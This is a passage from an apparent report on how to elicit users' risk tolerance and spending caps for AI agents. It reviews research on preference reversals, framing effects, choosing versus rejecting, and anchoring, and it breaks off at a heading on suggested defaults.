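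*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a study that fits this view rather well. Participants judged how serious a loss to society one death was, for each of 34 causes of death, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other, yet the two groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group put a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 of the standard, or $910,000, and the second put it at 0.89, or $8,900. The participants had a consistent sense of which deaths were worse, but it apparently wasn't attached to any amount of money.

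### How well measures of risk tolerance agree

Preference reversals make risk tolerance hard to measure. A student who chooses the P bet over a $ bet with the same average payoff looks risk-averse. But in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the selling prices for the $ bets were on average $3.56 above what the bets were worth, and only a risk-seeking person should hold out for more than the average payoff. An analyst would draw opposite conclusions about many of these students depending on whether she looked at their choices or their selling prices.

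Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, looked for this kind of disagreement on a much larger scale. They measured the risk preferences of 1,507 adults with six behavioural methods, all with real money at stake. In some, participants chose between lotteries, while others were more like games, such as the balloon task, in which each pump of a balloon on a screen earns more money but may burst it.

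Only 13% of participants fell on the same side of risk neutrality in all six methods, compared with 9% when the results were shuffled at random. Nobody counted as risk-seeking in the balloon task, but 79% of the same people did in a card game. People's ranks were not much more consistent. The rank correlations between methods ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 means two methods put everyone in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

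Pedroni and colleagues examined whether misunderstood probabilities, error-prone tasks, or the wrong model could be hiding a stable preference. Correcting for numerical skill and measurement error left the result much the same. Using prospect theory instead of expected utility did not reveal consistent traits such as loss aversion either. In two of the lottery methods, the typical participant gave losses 1.36 and 1.64 times the weight of gains, but in the card game the figure was 0.43, so gains counted for more than losses. The researchers suggest that people may construct risk preferences when someone elicits them.

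A second analysis of these participants is more encouraging. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared 39 measures, including behavioural tasks, questionnaires about attitudes to risk, and reports of how often people smoked, gambled or did other risky things. The behavioural measures again agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.08 with one another and 0.06 with the questionnaires. The questionnaire measures agreed better with one another, but their average correlation was still a modest 0.20.

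The researchers then used a statistical model to look for a general factor, a single trait that would account for what the measures had in common. Intelligence research does the same, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference in the questionnaires and the reports of risky behaviour, but hardly any trace of it in the behavioural tasks. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, compared with an average of 0.46 for the behavioural measures.

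The general factor is stable, but it explains only part of how people respond to risk. The model explained only 31% of the total variation, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or just under a fifth of the total. More specific factors, such as financial or health risk, accounted for some of the rest.

Some of the questionnaire items are very simple, such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person or do you try to avoid risks?" The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues have studied a version from a large German household survey, in which people rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Although the question is vague, it produces steadier answers than carefully designed lotteries played for money. Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer it by recalling what they have done in real life, and those memories don't change much in six months. People have no such memories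 to draw on in a new lottery task, so they have to rely on how the task presents the options.

There is fairly good evidence that the questionnaires measure a real trait and not only a stable self-image. Self-image alone could produce consistent answers, since someone who thinks of herself as a daredevil will say so twice, whatever she actually does. But Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity, where people's descriptions of themselves correlate at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who know them. For behavioural tasks, the figure is about 0.1. The general factor that Frey and colleagues found also extended to smoking and other specific behaviours, although participants reported those behaviours themselves. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had observed the behaviour directly.

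### A stable disposition without a stable number

These results most plausibly mean that people have a broad, fairly stable disposition towards risk but no stable number for a particular limit. A correlation of 0.85 means that people mostly keep their rank relative to one another. A company could learn from a questionnaire that the owner is more cautious than four users in five, and this would probably still be true six months later, but the company couldn't work out a dollar limit from her rank. Pedroni and colleagues make the same complaint about the questions banks ask investors, which rank clients but can't be used to calculate what a client would accept in a new situation.

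How much this matters depends on how the company uses the number. Suppose it calculates a cap as in the earlier example, for a user who catches 60% of mistakes and values her attention at $0.50 per question, and that one method gives her an R of $50 while another gives $200. If the agent makes errors in 1% of purchases, the best cap is $49 with the lower R and $70 with the higher one, and she might not care much about the difference. If the agent makes errors in 0.1% of purchases, the caps are $144 and $329. An unstable R therefore matters more as agents become more reliable.

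If the company asks for the cap directly, the user's guess about errors and her dislike of interruptions may also shift with the question. The basic-value view then suggests asking about the parts she does have views on, such as which losses she could not forgive, and helping her work out the rest. Gregory and colleagues recommend something similar for environmental surveys. They want survey designers to work as architects who build a defensible value with the respondent, rather than as archaeologists who dig up one already there.

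### Telling unstable answers apart

An answer that changes from one occasion to the next isn't necessarily worthless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort unstable answers by what they reveal about a person. Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate or compare a model's responses and developers train the model to produce responses that people rate highly. The method assumes that the ratings express preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

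- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference draws on real considerations, but which ones come to mind depends on the occasion.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a rater who misreads the task.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though she may not have settled it completely.

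They applied this scheme to 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical chatbot exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could reasonably seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.

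These proportions don't measure how common unstable answers are, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgment of whether a topic is something people can have a preference about. A bored rater and a rater with no opinion could give "Hello" the same three scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which makes boredom less likely to be the full explanation.

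Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some of the variation is legitimate. A person who picks one response over another in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and a developer can defensibly train on that. The variation is a problem when her answers depend on things that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, rather than on considerations she has reason to weigh.

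The same distinction applies to limits on an agent. If the owner allows $500 when she has a work trip in mind and $200 when she thinks of her savings, both numbers reflect something she cares about, and the agent may need two caps instead of an average of $350. If her answer depends on which option the screen lists first, the system shouldn't store either answer as her policy. She may also have no view on some permissions, such as archiving old calendar invitations. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research showing that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". If a page offers only "allow", "ask" and "never", the system can't tell a user with no opinion from one who feels strongly.

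## How the wording of a safety question changes the answer

A user who decides on her risk limit while answering a question about it has little to go on except the words on the screen. A company can describe the same risk accurately in several ways, and experiments on disease, road safety and gambling suggest that the description it chooses could change the limit she sets.

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from describing the same facts differently. Two descriptions give the same facts if a reader could work out each from the other by logic or arithmetic alone. "The agent books the right ticket 99% of the time" and "The agent books the wrong ticket 1% of the time" pass this test. Adding "usually because it confuses two dates" to the second would fail it, because the reader learns the cause. A user may sensibly change her limit after learning something new, but expected utility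 theory requires her to give the same answer to equivalent descriptions, a requirement decision theorists call description invariance.

Whether two descriptions of a risk are equivalent can depend on background knowledge. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 action in 1,000 has a 63% chance of at least one mistake over 1,000 actions, but only if its mistakes are independent. A user who didn't know her agent would take 1,000 actions also learns that from the second description.

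A settings page has to frame its questions in some way. The table shows four pairs of frames for the same question about an agent that buys tickets. In the first pair, checking takes $2 worth of the user's time and catches every mistake.

| What varies | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses | "Check a $200 ticket and you keep $198 for certain. Skip the check and you have a 99% chance of keeping $200 and a 1% chance of keeping nothing." | "Check a $200 ticket and you lose $2 for certain. Skip the check and you have a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $200." |
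| Allowing or blocking | "Which tickets may the agent buy without asking?" | "Which tickets must the agent not buy without asking?" |
| One action or a period | "The agent makes a mistake in 1 purchase in 1,000. May it buy without asking?" | "Over 1,000 purchases, the agent has a 63% chance of at least one mistake. May it buy without asking?" |
| One gamble or a series | "A nonrefundable ticket saves you $10 but carries a 1% chance of losing $200. May the agent buy it without asking?" | "Over 200 nonrefundable tickets, you save $2,000 and lose about $400 to mistakes. May the agent buy them without asking?" |

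None of the experiments below involved AI agents, so the predictions about limits are inferences from other domains.

### Gains and losses

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing experiment. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% preferred the certain program. A second group chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% preferred the gamble.

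Prospect theory attributes the switch to a change in reference point. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses.

For the $200 ticket, checking is the certain option. If the result carries over, the owner will choose "ask" more often when the page describes what she keeps, and "allow" more often when it describes what she loses. But the disease problem used a one-in-three chance, while the chance of a wrong ticket is one in a hundred. According to prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight, which would push her towards checking even under the loss wording. The effect could therefore be much smaller for an agent's rare mistakes.

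A company is more likely to describe the agent than the user's final balance. In many experiments, people judged something more favourably when it was described in positive terms, such as a medical treatment with an "80% survival rate" instead of a "20% mortality rate". By analogy, describing an agent as "right 99% of the time" should produce a looser limit than describing it as "wrong 1% of the time". Positive wording could therefore loosen or tighten a limit, because praising the agent makes "allow" look better, while describing what the user keeps makes the certain option look better.

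### Allowing and blocking

Shafir (1993), in *Choosing versus rejecting*, found that asking people what to allow and asking them what to block may not give complementary answers. Psychologists usually treat this as a failure of procedure invariance, because the task changes along with the words. In one of Shafir's eight problems, 170 people imagined themselves on the jury in a custody case. One parent was average in income, health and working hours. The second had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. The second parent was chosen by 64% of those asked who should get custody and by 55% of those asked who should be denied it. Complementary answers would add up to 100%, but these add up to 119%.

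Shafir's explanation was that people look for good points when they choose and bad points when they reject, so an option with plenty of both is often picked under either question. Nonrefundable tickets are a bit like the parent with striking good and bad points, because they are cheap but the money is lost if the date is wrong. On this account, the owner would be more likely to permit them when the page asks what to allow than when it asks what to block.

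The evidence for this has weakened. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight problems with 1,026 Americans. Two problems showed a similar effect, two showed the opposite and four showed none, and the average effect was about zero. In the custody problem, the total fell to 102%. An earlier international project, Many Labs 2, had found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a database of replications.

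Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, accept that the original custody problem no longer works, but attribute this to its details. People in the original pilot tests saw the average parent as neutral. In new ratings that Shafir and Cheek collected, people saw average working hours and a "reasonable rapport" with the child as quite good. Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions, using qualities that people now rate as neutral, good or bad in roughly the right mixture. These produced totals of 128% and 119%, with more than 550 participants each. The effect is probably real under the right conditions, but a designer would have to pilot each permission to know whether those conditions hold.

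A rival explanation, the accentuation hypothesis, is that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so the differences between options count for more when they choose. This leads to a different prediction for agents, that asking users to choose will exaggerate whichever way they already lean. The replication data fit this rather well. In one problem, 82% of participants chose a lottery with large gains and losses, while 69% kept it when asked which lottery to give up. An election candidate with striking strengths and weaknesses was unpopular under both questions, with 9% of participants voting for the candidate and 29% keeping the candidate when asked whom to vote against. Ganzach (2025) defends this reading in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*.

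If accentuation is right, asking what to allow will loosen the limit on actions the owner already favours and tighten it on those she dislikes, so nobody could predict the direction from the wording alone. Yoon (2018), in *Procedure Invariance Violations in Consumer Behavior*, found that people deliberated more when rejecting options than when choosing them, which is one modest reason to ask what to block. The two questions also set different defaults, which separately influence the answer. An unticked box leaves an action blocked when the question asks what to allow, and allowed when it asks what to block.

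### One action and a thousand actions

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 action in 1,000, so that each action has a 0.999 chance of going right. If mistakes are independent, the chance that n actions all go right is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. For an error rate p, the chance of at least one mistake is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

By this formula, the chance of at least one mistake is 9.5% after 100 actions, about 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000. An agent that takes 20 actions a day reaches 1,000 in 50 days. If mistakes come in clusters, for example because the agent misreads the same date format all week, a run without mistakes is more likely than the formula implies, but a run with mistakes contains more of them.

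In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chances rise to about 1% for death and 33% for a disabling injury. The researchers gave 79 people, mostly students, either the figures for one trip or the figures for 40,000. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or airbags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

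The study is weaker evidence for a pure framing effect than it first appears. The single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important", so these arguments may have caused much of the difference between the groups' answers. The researchers measured only what people said they would do.

Another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe suggests why the period might matter. Players of a farm management game could insure against five hazards for $500 each, and every hazard had an average loss of $495. The most common hazard had a 25% chance of costing $1,980, and 73% of players insured against it. The rarest had a 0.2% chance of costing $247,500, which meant losing the farm, and only 33% insured against it. Expected utility theory with a concave utility curve predicts the opposite, because insurance is worth most against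 losses a person can't bear. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people have a limited capacity for worry and tend to ignore threats with a probability near zero. Adding up the risk over a long period could make the probability high enough for people to notice.

The owner would therefore probably set a tighter limit after reading "63% over 1,000 purchases" than after reading "1 in 1,000". But asking about each of 1,000 purchases at $200 would save her $120 on average and cost her $500, given the catch rate and cost of attention from the earlier table of caps. Even the cautious user, whose best cap was $224 at this error rate, should let the agent make these purchases without asking. The 63% figure includes the risk of a mistake over all 1,000 purchases but not the 1,000 interruptions. The seat-belt figures likewise included the accidents over 40,000 trips but not the effort of buckling up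 40,000 times.

### A single gamble and a series

Thinking about many actions at once can also make people bolder. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that people sometimes reject a single play of a gamble but accept repeated plays of it. Physicians made different choices when they considered cases one at a time than when they considered them together.

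This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because ten plays are a different prospect from one. With an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, a person loses money half the time on one play, but only 17% of the time over ten. To isolate the effect of the frame, an experimenter has to keep the bets the same and change only how people consider them.

In 1997, the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested whether people bet differently when they decide for several rounds at once. Participants received some money in each of nine rounds and decided how much to bet on a gamble with a one-third chance of a profit of 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing the stake. Some participants decided and saw the result every round, while others decided for three rounds at a time and bet more. A likely reason is that a single bet loses money 67% of the time, while three equal bets lose money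 overall only when all three fail, which happens 30% of the time.

A large 2017 study cast doubt on the finding because the effect disappeared when investment returns were more realistic. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, 2024) then tested the original design and five variations on 2,245 students. In all six versions, participants who decided for three rounds at a time took more risk, by 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations. In the most realistic version, they invested 12 percentage points more of their balance.

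Moher and Koehler (2010), in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, also found that people bet more when shown three identical gambles together. But the effect disappeared when the gambles had slightly different chances of winning, from 30% to 37%, and when people had to choose between a gamble and a sure gain instead of deciding how much to bet. For agents, these exceptions matter more than the average effect, because an agent's actions vary far more than those gambles and "allow" or "ask" is an either-or choice. This gives some reason to expect a higher spending cap when the page describes a long run of similar purchases, but little reason to expect a change in an "allow" or "ask" setting.

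An agent's mistakes are also rarer than the losses in these experiments, and larger compared with the gains. Suppose a nonrefundable ticket saves $10 but has a 1% chance of losing $200. One wrong ticket cancels the savings on 20 purchases, so the owner's chance of losing money overall rises from 1% with one ticket to 9.6% with ten. Over 200 tickets, she is almost certain to come out ahead. A page that showed the combined results for ten tickets might therefore make her more cautious, while one that showed them for 200 might make her bolder.

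### Whether users are right to respond to a frame

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that many framing effects are reasonable responses to information. People tend to describe a medical treatment by its death rate when more patients die under it than under other treatments, and to describe things they like in positive terms. A listener who notices this can learn something from the choice of words, even when another description would be logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

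They and two colleagues tested the idea with descriptions of a basketball player. One group read either how many shots the player had made or how many he had missed, then estimated the average for other players. Those who read about shots made gave a lower average, which made this player look better. The researchers then gave these estimates as background facts to a second group, who all read the same neutral description of a player. This group rated the player more highly when the estimates came from someone who had read about shots made. The inferences were enough to reproduce the framing effect without any difference in wording.

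Information leakage is a good explanation for why users respond differently to "right 99% of the time" and "wrong 1% of the time". A first-time user doesn't know how often agents make mistakes, so she may infer from "right" that this agent does better than most. Information leakage may also explain part of the seat-belt result, since a person who quotes lifetime odds probably thinks the risk deserves attention.

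This explanation fits the grouped gambles less well. Participants knew the odds, so they had little left to infer. If they had taken the grouping as a hint to bet more, the hint should also have worked for Moher and Koehler's slightly different gambles. The explanation also doesn't readily account for why people would choose the same parent more often both when awarding custody and when denying it. Shifts in attention seem to explain the custody result better, and Sher and McKenzie accept that some effects of context are not rational.

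A user may be wrong to treat a company's wording as advice, even where the same inference would be reasonable in conversation. A friend who says "it's right 99% of the time" is probably trying to inform her. A company can instead choose its wording by testing several accurate versions and keeping the one that leads users to grant the most permissions. The company also shows the same sentence to someone with $300 in the bank and someone with $300,000, so the sentence can't be advice about what either can afford to lose.

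Under the leakage account, therefore, the user may reason sensibly and still enter a poor limit. If she picks a $500 cap because the company's wording suggested that the agent was unusually reliable, her cap depends partly on a belief that may be false. The basketball experiment suggests that stating the comparison openly could partly solve this problem. A page could show the agent's error rate next to the rate for similar agents, so that the user doesn't have to guess from the wording which is higher.

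## How numbers in a question pull the answer

The box where a user enters her spending cap may already show an example, such as "$200" in grey. An anchor is a number that a person sees before answering and that pulls her answer towards itself, which can happen even when the number has nothing to do with the question. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes a study in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after it. They then guessed the actual year, which was 451. People whose digits formed a higher number guessed later years. Anchors affect experts too. In another study, estate agents who had toured a house valued it more highly when the researchers gave them a higher listing price.

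Psychologists often measure the strength of an anchor with the anchoring index. They show one group a low anchor and another group a high one, and calculate

index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers were as far apart as the anchors. Suppose a company shows one group of new users an example cap of $50 and another group an example of $500. If the median answers are $90 and $270, the answers differ by $180 and the anchors by $450, so the index is 0.40. The index doesn't show which group's answers were closer to what users would have chosen without an example. To find out, the company would need a third group that sees no example.

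### Three explanations and their remedies

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, which Lichtenstein and Slovic also used to explain why people overprice bets with a large prize. A user who sees $500 takes it as a starting point, decides it is too high, and moves down until she reaches an amount that seems acceptable. If anything from $100 to $300 would seem acceptable, she stops near $300. Had she started from $50, she would have moved up and stopped near $100. On this account, the remedy is to get her to adjust further, for example by giving her more time or rewarding accuracy.

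Chapman and Johnson cite an experiment by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman that counts against this explanation. One group estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. The researchers then chose a high anchor that only 15% of the group's estimates exceeded, and asked new participants whether the true figure was above or below it. Far more than 15% said it was above. These participants had not yet given an estimate, so Chapman and Johnson conclude that anchoring doesn't require adjustment. The participants may have made silent estimates first, so the experiment isn't quite decisive. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested whether people move in one direction away from an anchor and found no evidence that they do.

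Chapman and Johnson prefer a second explanation, selective retrieval. A person who compares an item with an anchor thinks mainly of the features that fit the anchor. A low price for a bus trip may bring to mind hard seats and diesel fumes, and a high price a tour bus with reclining velour seats. In one experiment, people recognized words such as "snow" faster after considering whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 5°C, and words such as "sun" faster after considering 20°C. By analogy, a user who sees $500 may think of flights and hotels she wants the agent to book without delay, while one who sees $50 may think of a wrong order she can't return.

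On this account, the remedy is to prompt people to think of features that don't fit the anchor. Chapman and Johnson found that such prompts reduced anchoring, even when the anchors were random. Prompts for features that did fit had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of them. A settings page could therefore ask the owner to name a purchase for which $500 would be far too much. Just telling her to think carefully could strengthen the anchoring, because the effect was larger among people who had first listed features of the item.

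A third possibility is that the anchor distorts the response scale. The user's view of the purchases stays the same, but the number she uses to express it changes. She may want the agent to handle only small purchases, and $300 looks small next to $5,000 but large next to $50. Thinking of reasons against the anchor shouldn't help much, because she has no mistaken view to correct. Printing some familiar prices beside the box should help more, as should letting her answer without numbers, for example by sorting a list of purchases into those the agent may make and those it must ask about.

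### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Anchors can also affect what people do with their own money. In the first experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003), 55 business students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price. They said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then named the most they would pay. A few of these answers could lead to real purchases. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although the students disagreed about what the products were worth, more than 95% of them valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball.

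The second experiment used a sound with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After the 132 participants had heard it for 30 seconds, the researchers asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Over nine rounds, all participants then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. In each round, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had named a lower price heard the sound and received the computer's price, so it was in their interest to name their true minimum.

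Participants asked for an average of 40 cents after seeing the 10-cent anchor, 44 cents with no anchor and 60 cents after seeing the 50-cent anchor. The gap did not close over the nine rounds. Every group asked more for longer sounds, and the ratios between prices for different lengths were about the same in each group. Those who saw 50 cents often asked too much to get the job, and earned $1.53 on average, compared with $2.16 for those who saw 10 cents.

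Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. They explain it with a shopper who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an average wine, and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. Her preferences don't settle whether to buy the average wine at $25, but she has to answer, and she says yes. To be consistent, she now has to value the rare wine at more than $25. If she had said no, her prices might have been just as orderly but lower. Someone who saw only how her prices varied with quality would conclude that her preferences had been settled from the start.

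A third experiment, with 90 students, longer sounds and higher pay, showed that later prices depend heavily on the first answer. Students asked for $3.78 to hear a 100-second sound when it came first, but $2.01 when it came after two longer sounds. They asked for $5.16 to hear the 600-second sound when it came first and $7.15 when it came last. The students seem to have started from a vague figure and then moved up or down from their previous answer.

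The first anchor can also keep influencing people's answers after they see later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different unpleasant sounds, with anchors that either rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents or fell from 90 to 50 to 10. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63.

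The owner could set her limits in much the same way. Suppose she caps hotels at $200 because the page uses that figure as an example, then gives flights $400 because they cost more and books $50 because they cost less. The three caps are consistent with each other, so checking for consistency would reveal no problem, even if an example of $100 would have led her to halve them all.

Some of these results favour the scale explanation. In the third experiment, the anchors again came from social security numbers, and students with high numbers asked for 62% more to listen to the sounds than students with low ones. But the two groups ranked the sound about equally in a list of annoyances that included missing a bus and having a blood test, so the anchors had apparently changed their prices without changing their opinion of the sound. Ariely and colleagues point out that people should already know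 the value of a dollar, unlike that of a point on a loudness scale. They also produced the effect without money, by having people trade listening time against an unpleasant drink. Listening time is still a numerical scale, though, so this doesn't rule out the scale explanation, and they leave the mechanism open.

### How much of the effect survives

Later experiments mostly found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the product experiment in a laboratory, with students from the University of California, Los Angeles, and random numbers from a computer. The original correlations between anchor and price had ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the repeat, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 for 79 students who named selling prices, and were close to zero for another group who named the most they would pay.

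Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that social security numbers may not seem arbitrary to participants. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, a third of participants thought an anchor based on their own social security number was informative.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment on annoying sounds with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 19.6 euro cents after the low anchor and 25.2 after the high one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They counted any price above 100 cents as 101, as Ariely and colleagues had, and without this step the difference vanished.

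The table compares experiments on the sounds. The indices use average answers, because the papers report averages and not medians.

| Experiment | Anchors | Average answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, individual prices | 10¢ and 50¢ | 39.8¢ and 59.6¢ | 0.49 |
| Ariely and colleagues, first of three sounds | 10¢ and 90¢ | 33.5¢ and 72.8¢ | 0.49 |
| Ariely and colleagues, auction | 10¢ and 100¢ | 43¢ and 130¢ | 0.97 |
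| Maniadis and colleagues, individual prices | 10 and 50 euro cents | 19.6 and 25.2 euro cents | 0.14 |

In the auction, participants bid against others who had seen the same anchor. Their bids converged within each group but not between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups, so competition didn't remove the effect.

The Bologna result doesn't refute the original. Maniadis and colleagues put the standardized effect (the difference between the groups divided by the spread of individual answers) at 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.71. They estimate that the original effect was 0.94, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.38. The intervals overlap, and nobody can make a closer comparison because the original data are lost. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif argued that the new results were entirely consistent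 with the old ones and that the replicators were wrong to call them a failure to replicate.

Pooled results give a better idea of how large anchoring effects are. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers judgments of all kinds, found an average standardized effect of 0.83 across 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors. The effect remained large after correction for publication bias, but it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when the anchor and the answer measured different things, or when participants had an incentive to answer well. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, also note that anchoring is robust in its classic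 tasks but inconsistent in studies of preferences.

A random number therefore probably has a small effect on what people will pay or accept, and sometimes none. An example in a cap box probably has a larger effect, because it is in dollars, concerns the same question and comes from a company that users may assume knows the right answer. Even a small effect would matter, since with the Bologna index of 0.14, example caps of $50 and $500 would lead to answers $63 apart. By comparison, in the earlier calculation for an agent that makes errors in 1% of purchases, quadrupling the user's risk tolerance from $50 to $200 raised her best cap by only $21.

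### Anchors in professional elicitation

Decision analysts also show people numbers while measuring their preferences. Many estimate risk tolerance from certainty equivalents. Ariely and colleagues credit Eric Johnson and David Schkade with first showing, in 1989, that anchors can influence certainty equivalents. Johnson and Schkade asked people whether their certainty equivalent for a lottery was above or below a given amount, and that amount affected the certainty equivalents people then stated.

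A small change in a certainty equivalent can greatly change the estimate of R. For example, if a lottery offers an even chance of $100 or nothing, a person with exponential utility who values it at $40 has an R of about $122, while one who values it at $45 has an R of about $248. Two anchors $50 apart would produce this $5 difference in valuation with an anchoring index of only 0.10, so an analyst could double a client's apparent risk tolerance by opening with a different number.

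Fudenberg and colleagues tested this lottery and five other simple ones on 108 students and found no significant anchoring, with a highest correlation of 0.08. Chapman and Johnson had found a correlation of 0.45 with a more complicated lottery, which paid $287 with a 17% chance and $18.50 otherwise. Simple lotteries may be easy enough to value that people don't need the anchor. Still, the new experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter for R. For the even chance of $100, students whose random numbers were in the lowest fifth asked for $42 on average, and those in the highest fifth asked for $50. That difference could well be due to chance, since the average prices didn't rise steadily across the groups in between, but it is larger than the $5 that would double R.

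*Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) reports anchoring in a method that involves no gambles. A value function converts each level of something, such as monthly rent, into a score from 0 to 1. To find the rent that scores 0.5, the analyst looks for the amount where the client values a drop from €1,500 to that amount as much as a further drop to €700. The analyst usually begins by proposing an amount, which can act as an anchor.

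The 320 participants, from six European countries, imagined choosing an apartment by its rent and its distance from work. For rent, one group considered €860 and then €1,020, while another considered €1,340 and then €1,180. Participants then named their own midpoint. The average was about €1,036 after the low anchors and €1,092 after the high ones, or 0.42 and 0.49 on a scale where €700 is 0 and €1,500 is 1. Dividing this €56 difference by the €480 difference between the groups' first anchors gives an index of 0.12. For distance, the average midpoints were 0.40 and 0.45.

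As a consistency check, the standard procedure also has participants name the levels that score 0.25 and 0.75, and the analyst asks whether the midpoint divides the range between them into equally valuable halves. This check tends to miss anchoring because the anchor can shift all three points together, much as the owner's three caps could all be too high and still be consistent with each other. The method was also rather hard to follow. Sun and colleagues excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire for giving values outside the range or the same value for all three points.

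Sun and colleagues tested two remedies. One group saw no starting amount, and two other groups saw both a low and a high starting amount, one group in each order. The table shows the average midpoints.

| Starting amounts | Rent | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low only | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High only | 0.49 | 0.45 |

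The three remedies did not differ significantly from one another. The results were clearer for rent, as the overall test for differences in distance fell just short of significance. For both questions, the low anchors barely moved the midpoint from where it was with no anchor, and most of the shift came from the high anchors. The first experiment on annoying sounds had the same pattern. If it also holds for spending caps, a high example will loosen the user's limit more than a low example tightens it, but two experiments are weak evidence for this.

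An empty box is the simplest of these remedies, and showing two opposing examples did no better. The owner may still anchor on her last hotel bill or her bank balance. Those numbers at least concern her own life, though the bill may have little to do with how far she should trust an agent. If the page asks for several caps, her first answer can also anchor the next, so a company that leaves every box empty can still influence the limits through the order of its questions.

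## Suggested answers and defaults supplied by the AI system

An empty box doesn't help a user who has no cap in mind, so a company may want to offer an answer with the question. A suggested answer is any answer the system offers this way, whether as an example, an option or a recommendation. The table shows four ways a settings page could present the same $200 cap.

| Form | What the user sees | What it does besides showing a number |
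|---|---|---|
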